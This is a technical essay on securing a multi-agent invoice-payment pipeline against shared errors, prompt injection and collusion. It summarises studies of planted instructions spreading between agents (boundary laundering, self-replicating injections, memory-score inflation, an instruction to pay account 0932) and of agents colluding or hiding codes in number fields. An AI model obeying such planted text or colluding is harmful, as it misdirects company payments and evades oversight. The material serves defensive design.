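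The software could check claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, but a company has nothing similar for a new supplier's bank account. The defense also slowed the error but did not push it below the threshold. In one star, the lightest mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents with the error from 80% to 18%, but the fitted recovery rate was zero, so the error would have kept growing in a longer run. An invoice takes only a few steps, but the readers' shared notes on suppliers last for months, so a false claim stored there has much more time to spread.

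### Choosing the links for the invoice pipeline

For this company, whether the payer adopts an error matters more than what share of the agents do. One false invoice number that reaches the payer can cost $12,400, even if no other agent adopts it. A designer should therefore list every route from an outside document to the payer and, for each route, multiply the chances that an error gets through each step.

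Suppose ten false claims a year, each worth $12,400, enter through the readers, and an ordinary link has a 92% chance of passing each one on, as in the fitted chain. The table leaves out the limits in the payer's software.

| Routes to the payer | Chance a false claim arrives | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, matcher, checker, payer, with no real checking | 78% | $96,600 |
| The same, with a checker that stops 90% of false claims | 8.5% | $10,500 |
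| The same checker, plus a direct link from the reader to the payer | 93% | $114,900 |

The direct link makes the checker almost irrelevant. Someone might add the link for a good reason, such as letting the payer ask about a blurred account number, and it would barely change ρ or the diagram. The two-group layout passes this test because every route to the payer goes through the checker.

The one weak point in this arrangement is that the coordinator is told about invoices the checker has put on hold and can also message the payer, so a claim the checker has rejected could still reach the payer in one of the coordinator's questions. Since most messages between those two agents are about which payments are in transit, the company can make the link one-way, so that the payer reports its payments to the coordinator but receives messages only from the checker.

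Having too few links also costs money, because the readers' doubts reach the checker only if the matcher forwards them. In the earlier example, a checker that received the doubts missed an average of 2.4 duplicates a year. If the matcher forwarded only 78% of them, the rate for the better of the two forwarding layouts in *AgentCollabBench*, the checker would miss 3.7, at an extra cost of about $16,400. If it forwarded half, the extra cost would be $37,200. The company can avoid this by having ordinary code copy the doubt from the reader's record straight to the checker. This adds a one-way link from each reader, but the link carries only one field and ends at the checker.

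The company can tell from the logs when there are too many links. One sign is a claim that turns up in several agents' work within a round or two although only one of them opened the document. Another is agents citing one another as support for a number when none of them has checked the invoice. Corrections also take more work the later they come. In one of the systems that Xie and colleagues tested, a correction at the second step meant undoing one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth meant undoing 3.9 rounds. If the company has to correct the same wrong number in four places, it should look at which links carried the number and whether the agents who received it needed it.

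When agents have too few links, the logs fill up with relayed questions and late or garbled answers. Agents repeat work that others have finished, or hold an invoice while waiting for a fact that another agent already has. If the same question is repeatedly relayed along the same indirect route, the company should consider adding a direct link for that one fact, and recalculate the payer's routes before switching it on.

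## Choosing the form of messages so that planted instructions do not spread

The contents of a supplier's document can now reach the payer only through the checker, the route the white text took in the earlier example. The company can't remove the links along this route, because the pipeline needs them, but it can choose the form of the messages: free text, free text labeled with its source, fixed fields, or references that the receiving agent can't open.

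### How planted text gains authority

Prompt injection works because the task and the data reach the model as one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt, d is the data, and ‖ means joined end to end. Developers can add markers between p and d and train the model to respect them, but nothing guarantees that it will.

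The problem of planted instructions grows at each handoff between agents, because a message from another agent looks more like an instruction than a supplier's email does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted text that looks trusted after passing from one agent to another.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that planted instructions can spread from agent to agent if they also get each agent to repeat them. In the tests, one agent opened an email, PDF or web page, and others planned, summarized, edited and wrote. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history rather than all of it, because the instructions stopped spreading if one agent failed to repeat them. When agents saw only part of the history, planted instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got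 past the second agent.

The stronger model, GPT-4o, was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring planted text, but carried out the attack more accurately when it followed the text. Planted text could also exploit stored memory. In a simulated town of chatting agents, an importance score helped decide what agents remembered, and planted text written to inflate its score raised it from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without that inflation, the text stopped spreading after three turns. The readers' shared notes on suppliers could be exploited in the same way.

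Attacks built for one agent often fail against a team. In *Tipping the Dominos*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks that had worked on single agents in 37–77% of attempts, and neither ever worked on three multi-agent frameworks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a single agent only had to click a pop-up or give a wrong answer, while the team had to do something like delete a file. But when the researchers designed attacks around the team's topology, meaning who passed work to whom, 40–78% succeeded. The attacker needed to know the topology but had no access to the agents' messages or memory. A prototype defense based on how far agents should trust one another blocked 94.8% of the spread.

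*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that four defenses together cut successful injections in its six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%. That is a large improvement, but a fraudster can keep sending invoices. If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is 88%. When an agent provides a route to a bank account, the company needs a defense that does more than make each attempt less likely to succeed.

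### Free text with a source label

The least disruptive change is to put the sender's name in front of each message. Lee and Tiwari found that this alone lowered attack success by only 5%. But none of the tested attacks succeeded when the system also inserted a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's, and 3% succeeded when it instead told agents never to modify the user's instructions.

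Those results are weaker than they look. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari wrote one to defeat it, which succeeded 76% of the time. They wrote all their attacks by hand, and they note that automatically generated attacks can get past this kind of defense.

A message's label should identify the original source of its content rather than the agent that sent it. The label "From the matcher" was true of the note that told the payer to use account 0932, but a stranger had written the original sentence. A signature alone would prove only that the matcher had sent the note. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that signed messages with a record of where their contents came from cut injection between agents by 91%.

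### Wary agents can be less useful

If the company keeps free text, it could tell its agents to be suspicious of that text. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry lab run by seven agents and gave one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests. They tried four defenses. Two were general warnings in the agents' instructions, and two were "vaccines", false memories of having safely handled a different malicious request.

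| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning to be alert | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning to be alert and tell others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and telling others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The trade-off was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Either warning prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests the model accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the first warning and 16.7% with the second. Each safety result comes from 36 runs, and zero explosions in that many runs could easily happen with a true failure rate of several percent. With GPT-3.5, the warnings made explosions more common.

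The vaccines hardly reduced cooperation, so a safer team doesn't have to be less helpful. The study used old models, one setting and twelve malicious prompts, and accepting odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation. Still, a company that tested only for attacks would not have noticed that the warnings reduced cooperation.

The invoice pipeline depends on at least one odd request, in which the checker asks a reader to open an unfamiliar document and return a few digits. A wary reader might refuse. If the checker can only choose from a short list of requests, and ordinary code delivers them, the reader no longer has to judge whether the checker has been compromised.

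### Fixed fields

Jacob and colleagues split an agent in two. The quarantined agent reads untrusted text but can't choose the system's actions. The privileged agent chooses the actions but sees only what the quarantined agent enters in a form. The form accepts whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. The software rejects anything else, so a sentence written by an outsider can't reach the privileged agent.

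They tried this on three tasks, the first two with GPT-4o and the third with GPT-5.2.

| Task | What the form contains | Tasks completed, before and after | Attacks that worked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | Times from a fixed list | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Type of bug, files and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

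The form did not reduce success where a few values held what the privileged agent needed. The bug-fixing agent had a third fewer successes because line numbers can't replace a bug report's explanation of what is going wrong. The researchers also needed considerable trial and error to find a form that worked even this well.

One part of the bug-fixing design is useful beyond fixing bugs. A planner that had seen only the form wrote three plans in plain language. A judge that had read the original report then compared them and returned the number of the best one. The planner could safely send plain language to the judge, which was exposed to outsiders, as long as the judge sent back only a number.

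The form doesn't prevent lies. A dishonest review can still result in a score of 0 for a product, though the shopping agent used the median score, which limits the effect of any one review. The researchers also capped the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

### References the receiver can't read

The narrowest message names a variable without including its value. In the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model stores its answer in a variable. The privileged model can then write "send the summary to Julie" without seeing the summary, and a program inserts the text.

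CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. Another program, the interpreter, runs it and calls the tools. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model with no tools and stores the answer. Planted text can change that answer but can't add a step to the program.

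A changed answer can still do harm. If the program is "find the supplier's account number in the email and pay it", an attacker only has to change the number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes protecting the order of the steps from protecting the data that flows through them. To protect the data, CaMeL tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against rules the designer wrote. A rule could refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email.

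CaMeL was designed for one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection failed when one agent passed work to another. They gave CaMeL to each of three agents and asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction, and a coordinator had them summarized. Neither of these agents changed its plan. But the coordinator then put the summary into the sentence it sent the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent made a new plan from that request, sent the applicants' details to Julie, and also emailed them to an outsider.

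The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and a separate set of variables, which holds anything that came from a tool. The interpreter blocks the call if any tool output gets into the instruction. The researchers tested the design with five models, making 949 attack attempts with each.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
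|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the gain came from protecting each agent separately. Only about nine of the 4,745 attacks got past this protection, all by boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection, but the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

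The protection made the agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If the first result showed that the task needed an extra step, the program couldn't add one. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program used without detecting the mismatch.

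An invoice pipeline should lose less than this, because its steps are the same for almost every invoice. Programmers can write the plan once, include a branch for each common exception, and send other exceptions to a person. Code can also check that a result is for the right supplier and dates. The formal guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes orders from one parent, so it doesn't cover a matcher and checker that question each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest a broader principle that does apply to them: information must not become more trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

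### Labels that software enforces

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older method from computer security. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The labels follow the data as the agent uses it, so if an agent combines a trusted purchase order with an untrusted email, its output is labeled untrusted.

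A model may ignore a source label in its text, so FIDES, a planner built at Microsoft, enforces labels in software. It tracks confidentiality and integrity labels and hides selected information from the model. Without this hiding, an agent that reads one untrusted email would have to label everything it writes afterward as untrusted. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report that FIDES can complete a wider range of tasks securely.

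*Flowsh* (2026) describes a rule that combines the two labels. It lets data go out if either the recipients are allowed to read it or no outsider could have influenced the decision to send it. This lets an employee deliberately share a file with someone new while preventing a planted instruction from causing the same transfer.

An integrity rule applied strictly would stop the invoice pipeline, because every amount comes from a supplier and is therefore untrusted. The company needs a step where code upgrades a value after checking it against the company's own records. If the order has $12,400 still open and the warehouse has recorded a delivery worth $12,400, the code can mark that amount as trusted. The code shouldn't upgrade a value just because an agent found it convincing.

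Two leaks are easy to overlook. The first can occur when a program makes a choice based on untrusted data. If it uses the fast approval route whenever an invoice is marked urgent, the supplier can influence the route, but CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies of this kind and leave the result labeled as trusted. The second can occur when the system refuses a request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes a tagged dual-model agent and finds that an attacker who sees its refused requests in full can learn about private notes, but one who sees only which tool the system refused learns nothing. If the company automatically tells suppliers about rejected invoices, it should send a standard notice instead of the refused request.

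### How much fits in an invoice record

Suppose a reader returns three fields: one of 4,000 suppliers, an amount of up to ten million cents ($100,000), and one of 365 dates. The number of possible records is

4,000 × 10,000,000 × 365 ≈ 1.46 × 10¹³

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so the record holds log₂(1.46 × 10¹³), or about 44 bits. A 300-word summary might hold 2,000 bits, roughly 45 times as much.

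At the same rate, 44 bits can encode six or seven words of English, which is enough for "approved, pay account ending 0932". The record's small size is therefore only part of the protection. The rest comes from the receiving program, which treats those bits as a supplier, an amount and a date and never turns them into a sentence.

The invoice number needs more care because suppliers choose their own. A field for 20 capital letters and digits holds 103 bits, more than twice as much as the other three fields together, and can fit an instruction such as PAYACCOUNT0932NOW. The message should therefore carry a reference to the number instead of the number itself. Code can then search the paid invoices for each possible reading of a smudged number, and the checker learns of a match without reading any text the supplier wrote.

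A false amount fits the form perfectly. Planted text could make the reader record $24,800 for the first delivery on the earlier order, when the supplier is owed $12,400. The whole $24,800 is still open, so the amount passes that check, and the company pays $12,400 for goods that haven't arrived. Comparing the amount with warehouse records would catch this. (Two colluding agents could also use the last digits of an amount as a code, which calls for other limits.)

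### Christiano's case for narrow inputs, and replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this trade-off years earlier in *universality and security amplification*. He worried that a message, such as a clever argument, might turn a cooperative agent against its group. Using ten copies of the agent would be no safer, because the same message would turn them all. He proposed breaking large questions into pieces so simple that none could contain an attack, and having a group of agents combine the answers.

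He felt "pretty safe" if an agent could receive only 10⁸ different inputs, "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰, and unsure in between. These thresholds are intuitions, and he expected someone to find a better definition of complexity than the one he used. The three-field invoice record allows about 10¹³ different inputs, which falls in the uncertain range. Adding a 20-character invoice number raises that to about 10⁴⁴, well past the number he considered unsafe.

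Christiano accepted that agents with narrow inputs would lose some abilities. For example, a translation gets worse if no translator sees a whole sentence. He called such an agent an "impoverished overseer" and hoped that enough of them together could still solve hard problems, partly by learning when to rely on outside experts.

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that the restriction is severe, because Christiano's range corresponds to phrases of only two to seven words from a 10,000-word vocabulary. With so few possible inputs, one could replace the agent with a table listing its answer to each. If a large collection of such tables couldn't do a job, neither could a large collection of narrow-input agents. Saunders also reports Wei Dai's objection that people use knowledge they can't put into words, and can use it only when they see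 the whole task.

Christiano replied with an example from image recognition. Two debaters argue about whether a picture shows a cat, then about whether it has pointed ears, then about the angle between two lines, until the judge needs to look at only one pixel. He had played this game three times and thought an honest debater could win quite easily. This suggests that a judge can sometimes rely on small pieces instead of seeing the whole, but three games are little evidence, and the method looks nothing like how a person recognizes a cat.

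*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* raises a different problem, that a group may understand something none of its members does, and then the members' good intentions don't carry over to the group's actions. The reverse happened with the suspicious invoice for goods not yet delivered, where every agent meant well and none could see the fraud.

In experiments by Jacob and colleagues, shopping and scheduling could be broken down into small values with no measurable loss in performance, but bug fixing could not. Reading an amount from an invoice is more like scheduling. Noticing something odd about a document is more like fixing a bug, so the company needs to let those messages carry more information and give the agent that receives them less power.

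### What each invoice agent should send

The doubt field described earlier covers only problems the designer expected, such as an unclear digit. A side channel can carry unexpected observations, such as "the letterhead looks different from last month's", to the checker's side but never to the payer.

The checker shouldn't read the notes itself, because a note could contain a planted sentence and the checker can approve payments. Code can instead pass each note to a separate model with no tools, which returns one of four choices: do nothing more, search again for duplicates, call the supplier on a known number, or hold the invoice for a person to review. The first choice leaves the normal checks in place, and the others add to them. Planted text could waste someone's time or hide a real doubt, but it couldn't make an approval easier to get.

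| Information | Form | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, amount, date | Fixed fields | Matcher, checker, payer |
| Invoice number | Reference that only code can open | Matcher, checker, payer |
| Expected doubts | Field name and possible values | Checker |
| Other doubts | Note of up to 30 words | Model with no tools, which sends the checker one of four choices |
| Supplier's own text | Free text | Readers only |

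Suppose three invoices a year have a problem that no field covers, and each would lead to a wrong payment of $12,400. If the notes stop two of these payments, the company saves $24,800 a year. Resolving notes on 2% of its 12,000 invoices, at $5 each, costs $1,200.

Letting the checker read the notes directly would be simpler. Suppose outsiders send 20 invoices with planted text each year, and each successful one costs the company $12,400. The expected loss is $3,720 a year at the 1.5% success rate that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for an unprotected Claude Fable 5, and the notes would still be worth having. At GPT-4.1's 36.1% rate, the expected loss is about $89,500, which is more than the notes are worth. With the separate model, the company doesn't have to guess which of these rates its attackers will achieve.

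The company can check the logs to see whether the forms are too narrow. If readers keep writing notes about the same problem, it should have its own field. If many invoices go to a person because the program has no step for them, the plan needs another branch. A form may be too wide if words appear in a field meant for a code, or if a phrase from a supplier's document appears in any message past the readers. The company should treat a copied phrase as a security failure even if no money has moved, because the next phrase to get through that way could be an instruction.

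## Keeping agents' judgements independent so that they do not fail together

Fixed fields keep a supplier's sentences away from the payer, but they don't stop the matcher and the checker from making the same mistake. When both miss a bad invoice, one may have influenced the other, for example if the checker saw the word "match" and looked less carefully. Or they may have made the same mistake independently because they share a model, a prompt or a source. If both are told to treat a new invoice number as a new invoice, both will pass the smudged copy even if they never exchange a message.

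Isolating agents stops them from influencing each other, but they can still fail together because of shared causes. A company can measure both effects by running the same bad invoices twice with payments switched off, first with the matcher and checker unable to communicate, then with the checker able to see the matcher's result. Suppose each agent misses 100 out of 1,000 invoices. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same invoices. If they both miss 42 in the first run, shared causes explain the extra 32. If they both miss 60 in the second, influence explains another 18.

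### What extra checkers and extra votes are worth

Suppose the company uses three checkers, each of which misses 10% of bad invoices, and any of them can stop a payment. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1% of bad invoices (0.1³). Now suppose half of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a smudge that none of them can read. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this case. An invoice defeats every checker with probability π, and otherwise each checker misses it independently with probability a:

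chance that all n miss = π + (1 − π)aⁿ

Here π is 5% and a is 5.26%, which keeps each checker's overall miss rate at 10%. All three then miss the same 5.01% of bad invoices, about 50 times as many as if they were independent. The figure stays above 5% however many checkers the company adds.

With 12 duplicates a year at $12,400 each, one such checker would let through $14,880 a year, two would let through $7,830, and three would let through $7,460. The third checker saves only about $370 a year. If it also wrongly held 1% of the company's 12,000 invoices, resolving them at $5 each would cost $600.

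Votes lose value in a similar way. If the errors in n answers have an average pairwise correlation of r, the answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of their error by n, and correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r. Five answers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent answers. Even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the use of this correction for votes to papers from 1989 and 1992.

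However, pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often a whole group fails together. The three checkers with a common cause have a pairwise correlation of 0.47. For three others with the same miss rates and correlation, the share of bad invoices that all three miss could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.3%. In a test of 67 AI models, Chen found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their correlations predicted 2.1%. A company should therefore count the cases that all its checkers miss.

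### Programs written separately still fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more.

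Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. The students had worked separately, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Some mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

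Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose the method, blamed a casual development process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and that the students had also tested their programs themselves. The students' programs failed less often than those in the critics' studies that reported failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults, although different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA study of 20 programs, by a group that included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

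Voting still reduced failures. According to the reply, groups of three programs failed about 40 times per million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the groups would have failed only about once per million tests if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40.

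In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

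Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of that original average came from one very poor program, which two good ones could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because two of their members failed on the same tests.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

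Newer measurements also show models failing together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of those cases may have been debatable, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But on a different test with clear answers, the nine votes were again equivalent to only two independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step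 on the sentence task raised the correlation to 0.46.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps only with its random errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its errors varied independently around a typical error for that question, so averaging the answers removed the random variation but not the typical error. Different models also tended to have similar typical errors, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 after the researchers limited the effect of extreme questions.

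Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that models share. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. For each multiple-choice question, at least one model answered correctly, but all the models failed the same ten open questions. An invoice reader has to write down a number, so the company should test it that way instead of asking it to choose between 4471 and 4477.

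### Whether discussion corrects errors

Influence between agents can make these shared errors worse. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models conform more and correct one another less. In its experiment, four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, decided in turn on 5,760 invented loan applications, and each agent saw the earlier decisions. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1%.

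The paper never defines "error correction", and its other results support only part of the argument. Changing the order of the agents moved the approval rate by 59 percentage points with a small model and by about 21 with the large ones. The large models were less sensitive to order, but a change of about 21 points is still far too large for a bank to ignore. When the agents answered separately and a judge combined their answers, the order no longer mattered. Model size still made a difference in this setup, with the small model approving 95% of applicants with low credit scores and a large one 75%.

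The loan agents also all saw the same application, so they had no new facts to share. In the comparison of 260 agent systems, agents that checked one another's work did make fewer factual errors.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers. Five copies of a small model first answered each question alone, then either voted immediately or debated for several rounds before voting.

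| Average accuracy on seven tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Immediate vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent adds the answers it hears to its own beliefs. If its peers are no more likely to be right than it is, hearing their answers makes the agent more confident but no more accurate on average. The model leaves out the possibility that good arguments persuade more than bad ones. The debate worked better when the researchers changed it so that correct answers were more likely to persist.

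With Qwen, at least one form of debate beat voting by one to three points on five of the seven tasks, including medical and commonsense questions. Voting had a higher average because it did better on arithmetic and school math. Debate's gains are weak evidence because they come from picking the best of nine forms of debate after seeing the results, but they do count against the idea that discussion only spreads the first opinion. The results better fit the narrower claim that agents with the same model and the same facts usually gain little from hearing one another's conclusions.

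### Answering first and sharing later

A designer can also choose when agents communicate. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had people in groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. In some groups, members saw one another's routes constantly, in others never, and in others only at intervals. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact had a high average and still found the best route often. They improved most when they saw one another's work after a period apart.

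The closest test with AI agents is by Choi and colleagues, whose agents also answered alone before sharing. More contact mostly made them less accurate. When every Qwen agent saw all the others' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. But the agents had no breaks between rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether intermittent contact would have helped.

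Anyone can see which of two routes is shorter, so agents can adopt the better one. An agent told "this invoice is fine" can't check that claim in the same way, though it can check a statement such as "we paid invoice 4471 last week". Agents should therefore record their answers alone, then share facts that the others can verify.

### What mixing models gains and costs

Using different models for different agents can reduce shared causes of error, but the benefit is smaller than it seems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models' judgments,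 that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The two models' error rates matter too. The table uses the earlier formula for an error that gets past two agents. The first checker always misses 10% of bad invoices, and the company faces 12 duplicates a year at $12,400 each.

| Second checker | It misses | Correlation | Both miss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | $6,300 |
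| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | $5,000 |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% | $6,400 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | $4,200 |

On these numbers, an equally accurate model from another family saves $1,300 a year, but a less accurate one saves nothing. A more accurate model from the same family is the best choice.

Chen's experiments also show that the benefit of voting depends on the models' accuracy. Among models of similar quality, a vote of three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. But when Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models of varying quality, voting scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones.

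A company that mixes models should choose them by how they behave, because the maker is a poor guide. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different families. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by testing how well their answers to ordinary prompts compress together. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, but the researchers tested it on exam-style questions, not on agents using tools.

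Mixing models also means the company has to write and test prompts for each one, repeat the tests whenever either model changes, and let a second provider see its invoices. Giving the agents different evidence may help more. Two models from different providers can both misread the same smudged scan, but a record of what arrived at the warehouse doesn't depend on the scan.

### What the invoice checker should see first

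The checker should form its own conclusion before it sees the matcher's. It needs the invoice record, the readers' doubts and the company's list of paid invoices. The checker can see the doubts because, unlike a "match" result, they don't give it a conclusion. Ordinary code can withhold the match result until the checker has recorded its decision and the searches it used to reach it.

Suppose the checker, working alone, stops 90% of the 12 duplicates a year. If seeing the matcher's "match" result first led it to approve a quarter of those it would have stopped, the company would lose another $33,480 a year. Suppose working alone also makes the checker wrongly disagree with the matcher on 2% of 12,000 invoices, which costs $1,200 at $5 each to resolve. Withholding the result is therefore worth the cost if seeing it would lead the checker to approve more than about 1% of the duplicates it would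 otherwise stop.

After the checker has answered, code can show it the match result. The checker may then change an approval to a hold, but it should change a hold to an approval only if it receives a new fact, such as a warehouse record of a second delivery. This rule lets the agents learn from each other without dropping a correct objection just to agree. It will delay some good payments, so the company should track how many holds turn out to be mistaken.

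The company should keep both the first and final answers. If the checker often disagrees at first but almost always ends up accepting the matcher's answer, the matcher is influencing it too much. If the two agents rarely disagree even at first, yet both miss the same test invoices, their errors probably share a cause, and more isolation won't help. The company should then compare their prompts and sources before paying for a second model.

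Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that works on real invoices, even when nobody knows the right answer. The company asks two checkers separately whether an invoice is new, and then whether it is a copy of one already paid. A checker that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and if both checkers do this, they share an error. In the study's tests of models' written answers, this method revealed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. It misses the error when both checkers answer that a duplicate is new and not a copy, because those answers are consistent. The company still needs to add known duplicates to find such errors.

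## Limiting the channels agents could use to collude

The matcher and the checker can miss the same bad invoice by accident. The checker and the payer could also let one through because both benefit. If the company scores them on how many invoices they clear, both do better when neither holds up an invoice, even a bad one that the company needs them to stop.

### What counts as collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) gives the usual definition: several actors coordinate to break rules or norms and gain an advantage at others' expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, make this measurable. If F is the score of the whole team's result, a group of agents colludes by at least Δ when

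F(normal result) − F(result with the group's choices) ≥ Δ

This formula measures harm, not coordination, so two agents that are bad at their jobs can meet it. It also misses a pair that takes a larger share for itself without lowering the total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also compare how well the pair and its teammates do, and have a language model judge the messages.

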